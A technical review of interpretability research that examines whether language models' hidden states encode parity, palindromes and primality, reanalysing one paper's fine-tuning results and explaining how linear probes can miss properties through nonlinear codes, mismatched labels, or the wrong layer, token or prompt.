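| Full parity | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Parity of the first half | 52.7 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| 3-bit parity | 50.9 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| 10-bit parity | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.7 |
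| Palindromes | 52.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Primes ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 58.9 |

Every parity score in the table is above 50 percent, but guessing could produce this result because each entry is the best of several scores. Three models with four choices of layers make 12 scores per entry, and the best of 12 scores from guessing averages 50.8 percent. The ten entries for full parity and 10-bit parity also average 50.8 percent. If each entry was also chosen from, say, six training settings for each model and choice of layers, the best of 72 scores from guessing would average 51.2 percent.

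The first version's appendix describes a safer procedure, which chooses the training settings by accuracy on the training strings. The revised paper's scores for individual models still look like the result of selection on test scores. It reports scores for the three fine-tuned models on six parity-related tasks, all with 100-bit strings, and 17 of these 18 scores are above 50 percent. If the models were guessing independently and there were no selection, this would happen about once in 14,000 tries.

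One of the six tasks works as a control. Its label is the parity of the string's SHA-256 digest, which nobody expects a model to learn from examples. On 100-bit strings, the best fine-tuned score is 51.2 percent both on this task and on full parity. Both scores were selected in the same way, so we don't need to know how many settings Singhal and colleagues tried to conclude that the fine-tuned model learned no more about full parity at this length than about a cryptographic function.

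Two parity entries are too high to be luck. The 52.7 percent for the first half of 20-bit strings is more than five standard errors above 50, and the 53.3 percent for 3-bit parity on 30-bit strings is more than six. At least one model had learned a rule weakly correlated with the label, which is much easier than computing parity. For 3-bit parity, answering "even" when at least two of the three relevant bits are 1, and "odd" otherwise, is right 75 percent of the time, so a classifier that weighs those bits more heavily than the other 27 can gain a few points.

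On 100-bit palindromes, by contrast, the three models scored oddly low, at 49.6, 49.6 and 49.7 percent. The best of several independent rounds of guessing should rarely fall below 50 percent. The models may have given almost every string the same answer, in which case a slight imbalance in the test set would give them all nearly the same score.

Fine-tuned models did learn something on other tasks. At detecting a fixed pattern of bits anywhere in a 100-bit string, the best fine-tuned model scored 61.5 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the best model trained from scratch. The training procedure therefore worked, at least for properties that a few neighbouring bits can reveal.

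### What the other learners scored

Singhal and colleagues also tested many other methods on the same tasks. The next table compares some of them on inputs of 100 bits or digits. XGBoost is a widely used program for training boosted decision trees, and TabPFN is a pretrained network that classifies rows of a table.

| Learner | Full parity | Palindromes | Primes | SHA-256 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
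| Fine-tuning, best of three models | 51.2 | 49.7 | 58.9 | 51.2 |
| XGBoost | 49.9 | 83.6 | 61.8 | 50.3 |
| Random forest | 49.8 | 77.8 | 58.7 | 50.6 |
| Support vector machine | 49.9 | 69.7 | 55.7 | 50.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.8 | 87.1 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| TabPFN | 50.1 | 49.4 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, prompted, no tools | 82 | 79 | 55 | 44 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, prompted, with tools | 99 | 91 | 62 | 46 |
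| GPT-5-Thinking writing programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.1 |

#### Palindromes

The paper attributes the classical methods' high palindrome scores to surface cues, local statistics that predict the label, but the data as described contain almost none. Flipping one bit in the first half of a random palindrome leaves that half as random as before. Each half on its own therefore has the same distribution in both classes, and a classifier can only tell the classes apart by comparing mirrored positions.

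A 100-bit string has 50 mirrored pairs, and each negative example breaks one of them. A rule that checks j pairs accepts every palindrome and rejects j/50 of the negatives, so its accuracy is 50 + j percent. Eight neighbouring bits contain at most four mirrored pairs, when they are centred on the middle of the string, so a rule that checks them reaches at most 54 percent. XGBoost would have to check about 34 pairs to reach 83.6 percent. Its 100 training strings include about 50 negatives, so each pair would be broken about once in the training data. XGBoost is very unlikely to learn 34 separate comparisons from so few examples.

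A learner is also unlikely to find the rule that compares the number of ones in each half, because the class means are equal. TabPFN is good at finding simple differences between classes, but it found none and scored 49.4 percent, which makes the classical methods' higher accuracy harder to explain. Perhaps those methods received extra inputs, such as comparisons of mirrored bits, or perhaps the generated strings differ from the description. Until the cause is known, the gap between 50 and 83.6 percent is poor evidence that decision trees detect something about palindromes that language models miss.

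#### Primes

On primality, by contrast, very different models reached similar accuracies. The best fine-tuned models scored between 58.9 and 62.5 percent at every length from 20 to 100 digits. BLOOM-75M, a much smaller network that Singhal and colleagues trained from scratch on 100,000 examples, scored between 58.7 and 60.3 percent. At 100 digits, its accuracy rose from 56.4 percent with 1,000 examples to 59.7 percent with 10,000, but only to 59.9 percent with 100,000.

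A plateau that doesn't depend on the length of the numbers suggests a shortcut that doesn't depend on it either, such as a difference between the classes in one or two digits, perhaps the last. Chance cannot produce a difference large enough to explain the plateau in 100,000 examples, so it would have to come from the way the numbers were generated. Divisibility by 3 fits less well because it would give 67 percent, and because it depends on the sum of all the digits, which should make it harder to learn for longer numbers. Until somebody compares how often each digit appears in the two classes, a fine-tuned score of 59 percent is no reason to think that a pretrained model contributes any knowledge of primes.

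#### Training from scratch

The same three architectures, trained from random weights on the same 200 strings, did better on full parity than the fine-tuned models. The next table compares their best scores with the highest accuracy that a single threshold on the number of ones can reach.

| Length | Best model trained from scratch | One cut on the number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 56.3% | 58.8% |
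| 25 bits | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| 30 bits | 52.4% | 57.2% |
| 50 bits | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| 100 bits | 52.2% | 54.0% |

The 56.3 percent on 20-bit strings is more than 12 standard errors above 50, so the model certainly learned something. A rough estimate of whether a string has many or few ones would be enough to explain this score and every other score in the column. A learner given the exact count as an input could do far better, because a 20-bit string has only 21 possible counts and 200 examples include the right answer for all the common ones.

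Repeated runs can also differ by much more than the standard error. On 20-bit palindromes, the first version reports 70.3 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B trained from scratch. In the revised version, the best of all three models reaches 62.7 percent. Both figures are below the linear ceiling of 75 percent.

#### Prompted models and written programs

Singhal and colleagues also put all 200 labelled examples into a prompt and used larger models to label new strings. They tested each model on only 100 inputs, which gives a standard error of 5 points. In the revised paper, they call prompting the strongest baseline on SHA-256 parity because one model scored 54 percent. But they tested six models this way, and if all six guessed at random, the best score would average about 56 percent.

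Some of the prompted scores are much too high to be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking labelled 82 of 100 strings correctly for full parity without tools and 99 with tools. A pretrained model can therefore work out the parity rule from 200 examples and apply it fairly reliably, but GPT-5-Thinking is far larger than the models in the fine-tuning table and reasons at length before it answers.

LLM-PV uses a language model to write up to five Python programs to explain 100 of the examples, runs each program on the other 100 and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With GPT-5-Thinking and tools, this gave 100 percent accuracy on parity, palindromes and primes. A program that computes parity would also score 100 percent on the palindrome data, so that score alone doesn't show that the program detects palindromes.

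When Singhal and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-Coder-33B to label 100-bit strings by full parity, it got 43 of 100 right, which is consistent with guessing. When they asked it for programs instead, one of the programs computed full parity exactly. The labels alone would have missed this ability, and a classifier trained on 200 strings could just as easily miss knowledge that the model would show in another format.

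### Why gradient training may need so many examples

The 200 examples contain enough information to identify the rule. There are C(100, 10), or about 17 trillion, possible 10-bit parities on 100-bit strings. A wrong one agrees with the label of a random string half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and 60 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. It can be found efficiently by solving linear equations modulo 2. Each example gives one equation, and each of the 100 positions is an unknown that is 1 if the position counts toward the parity and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-5-Thinking solved the 10-bit task by writing a program that solves these equations.

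Singhal and colleagues use the theory of statistical queries to explain why gradient training fails. In this theory, an algorithm can access the data only through averages, such as how often the third bit equals the label, and each average comes with a small error. Gradient descent resembles such an algorithm because every update uses an average over a batch of examples. Solving equations modulo 2 is different because it uses every individual example exactly.

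Averages reveal very little about parity. Write the parity over a set s of positions as f_s(x) = +1 for even and −1 for odd. For two different sets, the product of f_s and f_s′ is the parity over the positions that belong to exactly one of them, and its average over random strings is 0. The N candidates are therefore uncorrelated with one another. For any function g with values between −1 and 1, it follows that

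Σ_s (E[g(x) f_s(x)])² ≤ 1.

Suppose each query's answer can be off by about 1/√t. By this inequality, at most t of the N candidates can have a correlation with g larger than that error. For the others, the answer may be the same as if the labels were coin tosses. One query can therefore rule out at most about t candidates, so the algorithm needs about N/t queries.

More examples give more accurate averages, so t grows with the amount of data. The revised paper's proof handles this by treating a training run on q fresh examples, with each gradient value rounded to b bits, as about q·2^b queries with t also about q·2^b. The run can succeed only if q·2^b is at least about N / (q·2^b), which gives

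q ≥ constant × √N / 2^b.

"Success" here means an accuracy of at least 75 percent, with probability at least 5/6, whichever k positions count.

For 10-bit parity on 100-bit strings, √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound is 2.1 million examples if each gradient value has one bit, about 16,000 with 8 bits, and 63 with 16 bits. At ordinary training precision, the bound therefore doesn't explain why 200 examples were too few, let alone 100,000. For 3-bit parity, √N is about 400, so the bound is only about 200 examples even with one-bit gradients. For full parity, the bound is trivial because there is only one way to choose all the positions, so N is 1. The theorem also assumes that training changes one weight at a time and uses each example once, but the runs went through the same strings many times.

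The first version had a much stronger lower bound on the number of steps T needed to reach an accuracy of 50 percent plus ε when training with batches of B examples: T ≥ constant × N ε² / B^(3/2). With B = 20 and ε = 0.25, 10-bit parity would require about 12 billion steps. But the proof assumed that an algorithm designed for very accurate averages would also work with less accurate ones, which is not true in general. The revised bound is weaker because it does not rely on this assumption.

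The statistical-query argument still explains well why parity is hard for methods that follow average trends, since no simple statistic identifies the right set of positions. But it does not fully explain these scores, and the experiments with more data are better evidence. BLOOM-75M went through its training strings 1,000 times. On 10-bit parity of 100-bit strings, it scored between 49.1 and 50.7 percent with every training set size from 10 to 100,000 examples, while its training accuracy stayed above 99 percent. On 20-bit strings, it scored 53.9 percent with 100,000 examples.

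BLOOM-75M could learn a related rule. Singhal and colleagues changed each bit of the string according to its neighbours and used the parity of the result as the label. With 100,000 examples of 20-bit strings, the network scored 99.9 percent, so its failure on 10-bit parity was not a general inability to learn rules of this kind. At 25 bits, its accuracy fell to 50.3 percent.

Changing the training settings made no difference to 10-bit parity either. Singhal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B from scratch on 200 strings with five batch sizes and with eight learning rates, the largest ten million times the smallest. The best test score at any length was 51.1 percent.

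### What the scores say about the pretrained hidden states

If only the new classifier changed during training, top-k tuning would be the same as fitting a linear probe to the last layer. Every model in the table could therefore use any linear rule that reads parity from the pretrained hidden state, but 200 examples may be too few to find such a rule. In the earlier calculation for full probes, which also used 2,048 coordinates and 200 training examples, a fitted probe reached only 53 percent accuracy when the difference between the classes would have allowed 69 percent. Trainable layers add more than a hundred million weights to the search, which could easily make the rule harder to find.

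A very strong signal would probably have shown up. In the same calculation, a difference that allows 87 percent accuracy gave a score of 65 percent, and no fine-tuned parity score comes near that. The full-parity results are therefore some evidence against an obvious linear difference between odd and even strings at the last token of the last layer. They are weaker evidence about the middle layers, because the last layers of a language model prepare its prediction of the next token, and a property that a probe could read in the middle layers may be hard to read in the last one. Top-8 tuning starts from a middle layer in Llama-3.2-1B, but the layers above it would have to learn from 200 strings to preserve the property.

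On 20-bit strings, the fine-tuned models scored 50.8 percent on full parity and 52.4 percent on palindromes, while models trained from scratch scored 56.3 and 62.7 percent. Pretraining gave no visible advantage at this length, even on pattern detection, where the fine-tuned models were ahead at 100 bits. If the pretrained hidden states already made parity easy to read, the fine-tuned models should have needed fewer examples than models trained from scratch. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of model may need different training settings.

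High scores would have been just as hard to interpret. A model that reached 100 percent after fine-tuning might have already computed parity before it, or its trainable layers might have learned to do so from the 200 strings. Distinguishing these would require a linear probe, with every layer frozen and only the classifier trained. The table has no such "top 0" row, and the probe would need far more than 200 training strings to be informative.

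## How a linear probe can miss a property that is there

Even with unlimited training strings, a linear probe can fail to detect a property that the model has computed. The model may store the property in a form that isn't linearly separable, or the researcher's labels may not match the distinction the model represents. The property may also be readable only at another layer, at another token or after a different prompt.

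*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) studies Cloe, a language model converted so that its weights take only three values. A linear probe on Cloe's final layer predicted the answers to four-way multiple-choice exam questions with 26.2 percent accuracy, compared with 43.8 percent for the original model and 25 percent for guessing. The paper takes this as evidence that the knowledge is "substantially absent" from Cloe's hidden states. In a positive control on artificial data, the probe detected a planted linear signal with 100 percent accuracy, but that control covers only linear signals. The probe would also score near chance on Cloe if the conversion had left the knowledge in a nonlinear form, or in a form that can be read only at an earlier layer.

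### Nonlinear codes

Suppose a model computes the parity of a long string in two steps. It first finds the parity a of the first half and the parity b of the second half, and a middle layer stores each along its own direction:

h = a·u + b·v + other features.

The parity of the whole string is a XOR b. Ignoring the other features, odd strings have hidden states at u and v, and even strings at 0 and u + v. If all four cases are equally common, both classes have the mean (u + v)/2. By the theorem on equal class means, a logistic probe learns nothing and scores 50 percent, although separate probes for a and b would each score 100 percent. A better linear boundary for the whole string's parity would reach 75 percent, as it does for the XOR of two raw bits.

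Since a XOR b = a + b − 2ab, a linear probe can miss the XOR because it cannot compute the product ab. If the researcher multiplies the outputs of the separate probes for a and b and adds the product as another coordinate, logistic regression scores 100 percent. Some language models represent even arbitrary XORs linearly, so a linear probe can find them without the added coordinate.

A linear probe can miss palindromes in the same way if the hidden state contains only the difference between the numbers of ones in the two halves. This difference is 0 for palindromes and 1 or −1 for negatives with one flipped bit. A logistic probe cannot use the difference, but the square of the difference separates the classes perfectly.

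BlueDot's 2026 contest *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* used a network with almost exactly this geometry. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the network to predict eight yes-or-no features of short texts, such as whether the text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. A ready-made encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, and five further layers turn these into eight answers. After the second of these layers, seven features are represented linearly and one is not. Entrants had to identify that feature, describe its geometry and train a network with an even stranger representation.

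The nonlinear feature was "country", whether the text mentions a country. One entrant's logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.487 for it, while a small neural network trained on the same 64 coordinates had 0.987. On the other seven features, both probes scored at least 0.995. The full network correctly classified whether a text mentioned a country about 96 percent of the time, so the information had to be in that layer.

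The same entrant tested simple explanations before complicated ones:

- "Country" might have been a logical combination of two other features. The entrant tried AND, OR and XOR on all 21 pairs, and the best match with the labels was 51.2 percent.
- The two classes might have had different centres. Assigning each text to the nearer class mean gave 49.5 percent accuracy.
- The length of the vector might have mattered. Texts that mention a country had shorter vectors, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

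The partial success with length suggested that distance from some centre mattered, but more in some directions than in others. The entrant therefore reduced the 64 coordinates to the eight directions with the most variance and gave logistic regression their squares and products as well. This raised the AUROC to 0.973. The weights on the squares and products form a symmetric matrix A, their part of the score is xᵀAx, and the eigenvectors of A show which directions matter. One eigenvalue was more than three times as large as the next, and its eigenvector was close to the direction a linear probe had found for "food" (cosine 0.87). On its own, the squared projection onto the food direction predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

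So the network encoded two unrelated features on one axis. The sign of the projection gives the answer for food, and its distance from zero gives the answer for country. Country texts lie near zero, and the others lie further out on both sides. This is also a form of XOR. When another entrant multiplied a similar projection by +1 or −1 according to the food answer, a linear classifier reached 93 percent accuracy on "country".

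A third entrant checked whether the network used this distance by changing it and running the remaining layers. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer to "country" in 82 percent of cases, and moving country texts outwards reversed the answer in 99 percent. The other seven answers changed in about 1 percent of cases.

The puzzle shows that such codes are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. BlueDot describes linear features as the normal case, and one entrant suspected that BlueDot had trained the network specifically to defeat linear probes at this layer. Hiding a feature was also difficult. One entrant built a ring-shaped code for sentiment in a layer that all eight features shared, and a linear probe on that layer still scored 0.93. Another trained a network against a linear classifier that predicted "country" from two reserved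 coordinates. The linear AUROC fell to 0.519, but a small neural network still reached 0.974.

### How powerful a probe may be

A stronger probe may find a property that a linear probe misses, but researchers dispute what its success shows, because the probe may have learned to compute the property itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) covers both sides and reports that nonlinear probes have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

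For algorithmic properties that danger is serious. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes how Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) split a probe's average log loss into three parts:

loss = H(y) − I(h; y) + approximation error.

A probe's cross-entropy loss equals the label's uncertainty H(y), minus the information I(h; y) that the hidden state carries about the label, plus an approximation error that measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. For parity, H(y) and I(h; y) are both one bit, so they cancel and the whole loss is approximation error. If a neural network probe gets a lower loss than a linear probe, it is better at extracting the answer, but the loss doesn't show how much of the computation the model had already done.

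Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe can memorise. They gave each word type a random label and measured how well the probe learned the labels. This control is less useful for long random strings, because testing on new strings already rules out memorising. A probe that can calculate needs a different control, such as the parity of a randomly chosen set of positions. A pretrained model is unlikely to compute that particular parity, so a probe that does well on it is probably computing the parity itself.

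Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a principled way to strengthen a probe gradually. A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix Λ to score every possible next token. Replacing h with Ah and Λ with ΛA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every score the same, because ΛA⁻¹Ah = Λh. The two versions produce identical outputs, so conclusions about what the hidden state contains should not depend on which version the researcher has. Lee and Kondor also require a family of probes to have a limited number of adjustable weights, and they prove that the only families meeting both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and the natural next step is degree 2. Top-k probes fail the first condition, which is why rotating the axes can change their scores.

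A full degree-2 probe on 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million weights. Lee and Kondor instead use a few products of two linear readings. With one product, the score is

(v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + b,

which has about 6,000 weights and is enough for the XOR of two linear features. On a task that involves agreement between tokens, adding one such product raised the AUROC of linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of Pythia model. Their argument about coordinates is exact only for the final layer, so for middle layers it is a reasonable convention and not a theorem.

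Whether a degree-2 probe is too powerful depends on the property. On the raw bits of a 100-bit string, it can set two thresholds on the number of ones and reach 58 percent for parity, so a score of 90 percent on hidden states would mean that the model had done most of the combining of bits. The same probe is far too powerful for palindromes, because the number of mismatched pairs is the sum of (xᵢ − xₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)² over the first half of the string, which is a degree-2 polynomial in the raw bits. If the model only kept every bit readable at the last token, a full degree-2 probe could score 100 percent without the model having compared any bits. A stronger probe therefore has to be compared with the same probe trained on the raw input and on the untrained model's hidden states before its success can be taken as evidence of what the model computes.

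### The wrong label

The best-known example of a mismatch between a researcher's labels and the ones a model uses involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

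Li and colleagues then probed its hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes reached at most 79.6 percent accuracy, little above the 73.3 percent they reached on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3 percent, compared with 74.6 percent on the untrained network. This control seemed to show that the nonlinear probe was not computing the board state by itself, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

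In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer.

| Classifier | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
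| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The "black/white" and "mine/yours" labels differ only by whose turn it is. "Mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move. For an occupied square, "black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move". If the model stores those two features linearly, black and white discs have nearly the same average hidden state, and a linear probe can't distinguish them.

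The linear probe's overall accuracy of 75 percent hid how completely it failed to distinguish the colours of the discs. About 53 percent of the squares in the data are empty, and a linear probe can easily recognise these. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 76 percent. Separate accuracies for the three classes would have shown the failure.

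Nanda had described the discovery in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He noticed a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reversed pattern on even moves. He then trained a linear probe for black and white on odd moves alone, and it was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on even moves once he reversed its answers. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe had found "mine" and "white to move" and computed their XOR. If so, the nonlinear probe had computed part of the answer itself, and the comparison with an untrained network did not reveal this because an untrained network lacks the two features that the probe needs.

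The new labels also made it simpler to change the model's behaviour. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states, the model's predicted moves for the altered board had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) repeated the probing on a model they trained themselves. Their linear probes reached at most 75.8 percent accuracy with the black and white labels and 99.5 percent with "mine" and "yours". Their interventions worked mainly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were almost perfect, so the best layer for reading a property need not be one where it still influences the output.

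A similar mismatch could easily occur with bit strings. Suppose a model tracks whether the number of zeros is even, and the researcher probes for whether the number of ones is even. If all strings have the same length, the two labels always agree or always disagree, so a linear probe works equally well for both. If half the strings have even length and half have odd length, the labels agree on the even-length strings and disagree on the odd-length ones. A logistic probe across all the strings would then score 50 percent, while separate probes for even and odd lengths would score 100 percent.

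Numbers offer another choice of labels. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave the numbers up to 2,000 to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tried to recover each number from its last hidden state. For each digit t in base b, they trained a linear map from the hidden state to the point

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

on a circle, then read the digit from the angle. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on the other 200. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. When Levy and Geva treated the whole number as a single digit in base 2,000, they succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of cases. In base 2 they recovered 16 and 13 percent of the numbers.

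The comparison puts the whole-number probe at a slight disadvantage, because it has to place 2,000 values on one circle, only 0.18 degrees apart. Earlier work found that linear probes track a number's approximate size well. The low scores in most other bases are better evidence than this comparison that the models tend to represent numbers by their decimal digits. Levy and Geva also changed single digits in Llama by reversing the hidden state along the probe's two directions, which should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10. The model then gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases. That success rate is low for a proof that the model relies on these circles, but a comparable edit based on a linear probe for size succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases.

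A linear probe can miss even an easy property such as parity when a model encodes digits on a circle. Odd and even digits alternate around a circle of ten equally spaced digits, so both groups average to the centre. If the hidden state contained the last digit only in this form, a logistic probe for parity would score 50 percent. A probe for the digit itself could still read it, and the researcher could work out the parity from that. Levy and Geva found ordinary linear probes less effective than circular ones, though they don't rule out that the models hold other copies of the same digits.

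### The wrong layer, token or prompt

In BlueDot's network, a linear probe for "country" scored 99 percent after the first layer, 43 percent after the second and 96 percent after the third. A researcher who probed only the second layer would have missed the property. The second layer sets negative values to zero, which deleted a linear copy of the property and left only the distance code, which is nonlinear. The third layer then turned distance back into a linear signal. Large language models probably don't often change so abruptly from one layer to the next, but probing every layer takes little extra computation once the model has processed the strings.

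The token position can matter as much. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Probes on the last token did consistently poorly, and those that used all tokens did best, probably because the evidence is spread over the whole conversation.

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. Its score is

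Σₜ αₜ (v·hₜ), with αₜ = exp(q·hₜ + ct) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ + cs),

where hₜ is the hidden state at token t. The vector v reads the property, q determines how much weight each token gets, and c lets the probe favour earlier or later tokens. A probe with several heads adds up several such scores, each with its own v, q and c. If q and c are zero, one head averages over all tokens, and if c is very large, it reads only the last one. An attention probe can therefore match either of the usual choices in principle.

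In practice, attention probes improve only modestly on simpler probes. McKenzie and colleagues got their best overall results on development data with one head and no position term c, but the advantage over averaging was small, and averaging was better when training data was scarce. EleutherAI found that eight heads mostly beat averaging on one collection of data sets, while one head had mixed results. On the other collection, where the last token had beaten averaging, even eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. Since the last-token probe is a special case of the attention probe, this must be a failure of training, not of the probe's form. Training an attention probe is not a convex problem, so a low score from one is weaker evidence that the property is absent than a low score from a well-fitted linear probe.

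An attention probe can also compute part of the property itself. Before the first layer, the score of a head that ignores position can only rise or only fall as the number of ones grows. One such head can therefore only apply a single threshold to that number, which gives at most 54 percent accuracy on the parity of 100 bits. Eight heads can combine rising and falling scores into a curve that crosses zero eight times, which would give 79 percent before the model has computed anything. Training might not find that solution, but the possibility is a good reason to fit the same probe to the token vectors as a baseline.

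A probe trained at one token position does not reliably work at others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token gave worse results when it was applied to every token and the highest score was used. The class means and the spread of the hidden states differ between positions, so each position needs its own fit. The experiment did not test directions fitted on all tokens, which might have done better.

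A model may also compute a property only when the prompt calls for it. Predicting the next token after a string of random bits doesn't require their parity, so a model that can count ones may not do so. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this on a version of GPT-4o. They added a question about the text, asked for "Yes" or "No", and probed the hidden state just before the answer. The questions covered violence, harassment, film-review sentiment and whether an answer to a factual question was correct. Adding the question improved the probes considerably, especially when there were few training examples or the test texts differed from the training texts.

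*Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) found no such pattern. Relevant prompts clearly outperformed random ones only for BERT, and they sometimes lowered the score or helped less than a prompt for an unrelated task. The two studies used different models and different ways of extracting a vector, so it is hard to say which result would carry over to parity. A sensible experiment would include a random question of the same length, to separate the effect of the request from that of the extra tokens.

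The position of the question also matters in a left-to-right model. A question placed before the string can affect the hidden states at every bit, but one placed after it can't affect those states, and the model can compute the answer only at the later tokens. Success with a question shows that the model can work out parity on request, not that it does so whenever it reads a string. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, a probe placed after the reasoning may read the answer from the text.

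### The order of the checks

These explanations are worth pursuing only once the positive control works and the training set is large enough. After that, it makes sense to start with checks that are easy to run and interpret.

1. Fit the same linear probe at every layer, at the last token and on the average over tokens. The researcher can save all these hidden states in a single run of the model.
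2. Divide the strings by anything that could reverse the label, such as whether their length is odd, and fit a probe to each part. A probe that works on one part and gives reversed answers on the other points to a wrong label.
3. Probe for quantities from which the model could build the property. For parity these include the parity of each half and the number of ones, for palindromes the difference between the halves, and for primes the digits and the remainder after division by 3.
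4. Ask the model about the property in the prompt, probe just before its answer, and compare the result with a random question.
5. Add products of the features found in step 3, then try a probe with one learned product, and only then a small neural network or an attention probe with several heads.

The stronger probes come last because their success is the hardest to interpret. If one succeeds, the researcher can use it to choose a change to the hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes, as the entrant did with BlueDot's network. The researcher should run all five checks on validation data and keep one untouched test set for whatever seems to work.

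## Where parity and number properties have been decoded, and what that shows

Linear probes can decode parity from some models trained on tasks that involve it, and they can distinguish odd numbers from even ones in ordinary language models. Nobody seems to have published a probe for primality or palindromes on a transformer's frozen hidden states. The closest result for primality uses fixed word vectors, and the results for palindromes are mathematical constructions. When a probe succeeds, the model may have stored the answer during training, or the probe may be detecting another property that correlates with the label.

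### A transformer built to compute parity

Transformers can compute parity. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives hand-chosen weights with which a two-layer transformer recognises parity in strings of any length. A marker token sits at position 0, before the string, and the transformer gives its answer there. If there are n tokens, including the marker, and k ones, it works as follows.

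1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives every position the value k/n.
2. The MLP at position i computes (max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)) / n. This is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. Two attention heads in the second layer look for that mark. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference s between their results is positive if k is odd and negative if it is even.

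The string 10110 has three ones, so the MLP marks position 3. That position is odd, so s is positive and the transformer outputs "odd".

The transformer is 100 percent accurate, but its margin is tiny. For even n, the magnitude of s is 2 tanh(c) / n², where c sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. For a string of 99 bits, s is at most 0.0002 and the transformer gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.50005, so its log loss is almost the same as for guessing. Chiang and Cholak solved the problem of the small margin with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size.

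Without that step, a linear probe could easily miss the parity. One coordinate of the final vector contains s, which is about 0.0002 or −0.0002, while the coordinate with k/n typically varies by 0.05 between strings. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would hardly use the coordinate with s and would score near 50 percent. If the researcher first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, the probe would score 100 percent.

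A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Chiang and Cholak could not get transformers to learn parity from examples. Training is easier when the model can write down intermediate results. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can then train a one-layer transformer to compute parity. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model correctly answered 98.3 percent of questions about whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, after writing an average of about 1,700 characters of reasoning. A model that works this way does not need to have the parity in its hidden state when it reaches the end of the input string.

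Palindromes are easier than parity for some transformers. Hahn proved in 2020 that no transformer of fixed size recognises parity at every length if each attention head can read only the highest-scoring position. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) describes a two-layer transformer of this type that recognises palindromes. The first layer compares each symbol with the one in the mirrored position and marks mismatches, and the second checks for a mark. A linear probe could read these marks if they all reached the final position.

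*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can recognize palindromes of a fixed length. It computes a number that is 0 exactly when the string is a palindrome, and a small MLP then checks for 0. If the number can be positive or negative for other strings, a linear probe for palindromes may fail before the MLP but succeed after it. The construction depends on very precise numbers, so it is weak evidence of what a trained model would do.

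### Parity in models that track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that a linear probe could read parity in some trained models but not in others that did the same task. Each input was a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model had to give the order of the objects after every step. They generated a million sequences, fine-tuned models on 90 percent of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments used Pythia-160M.

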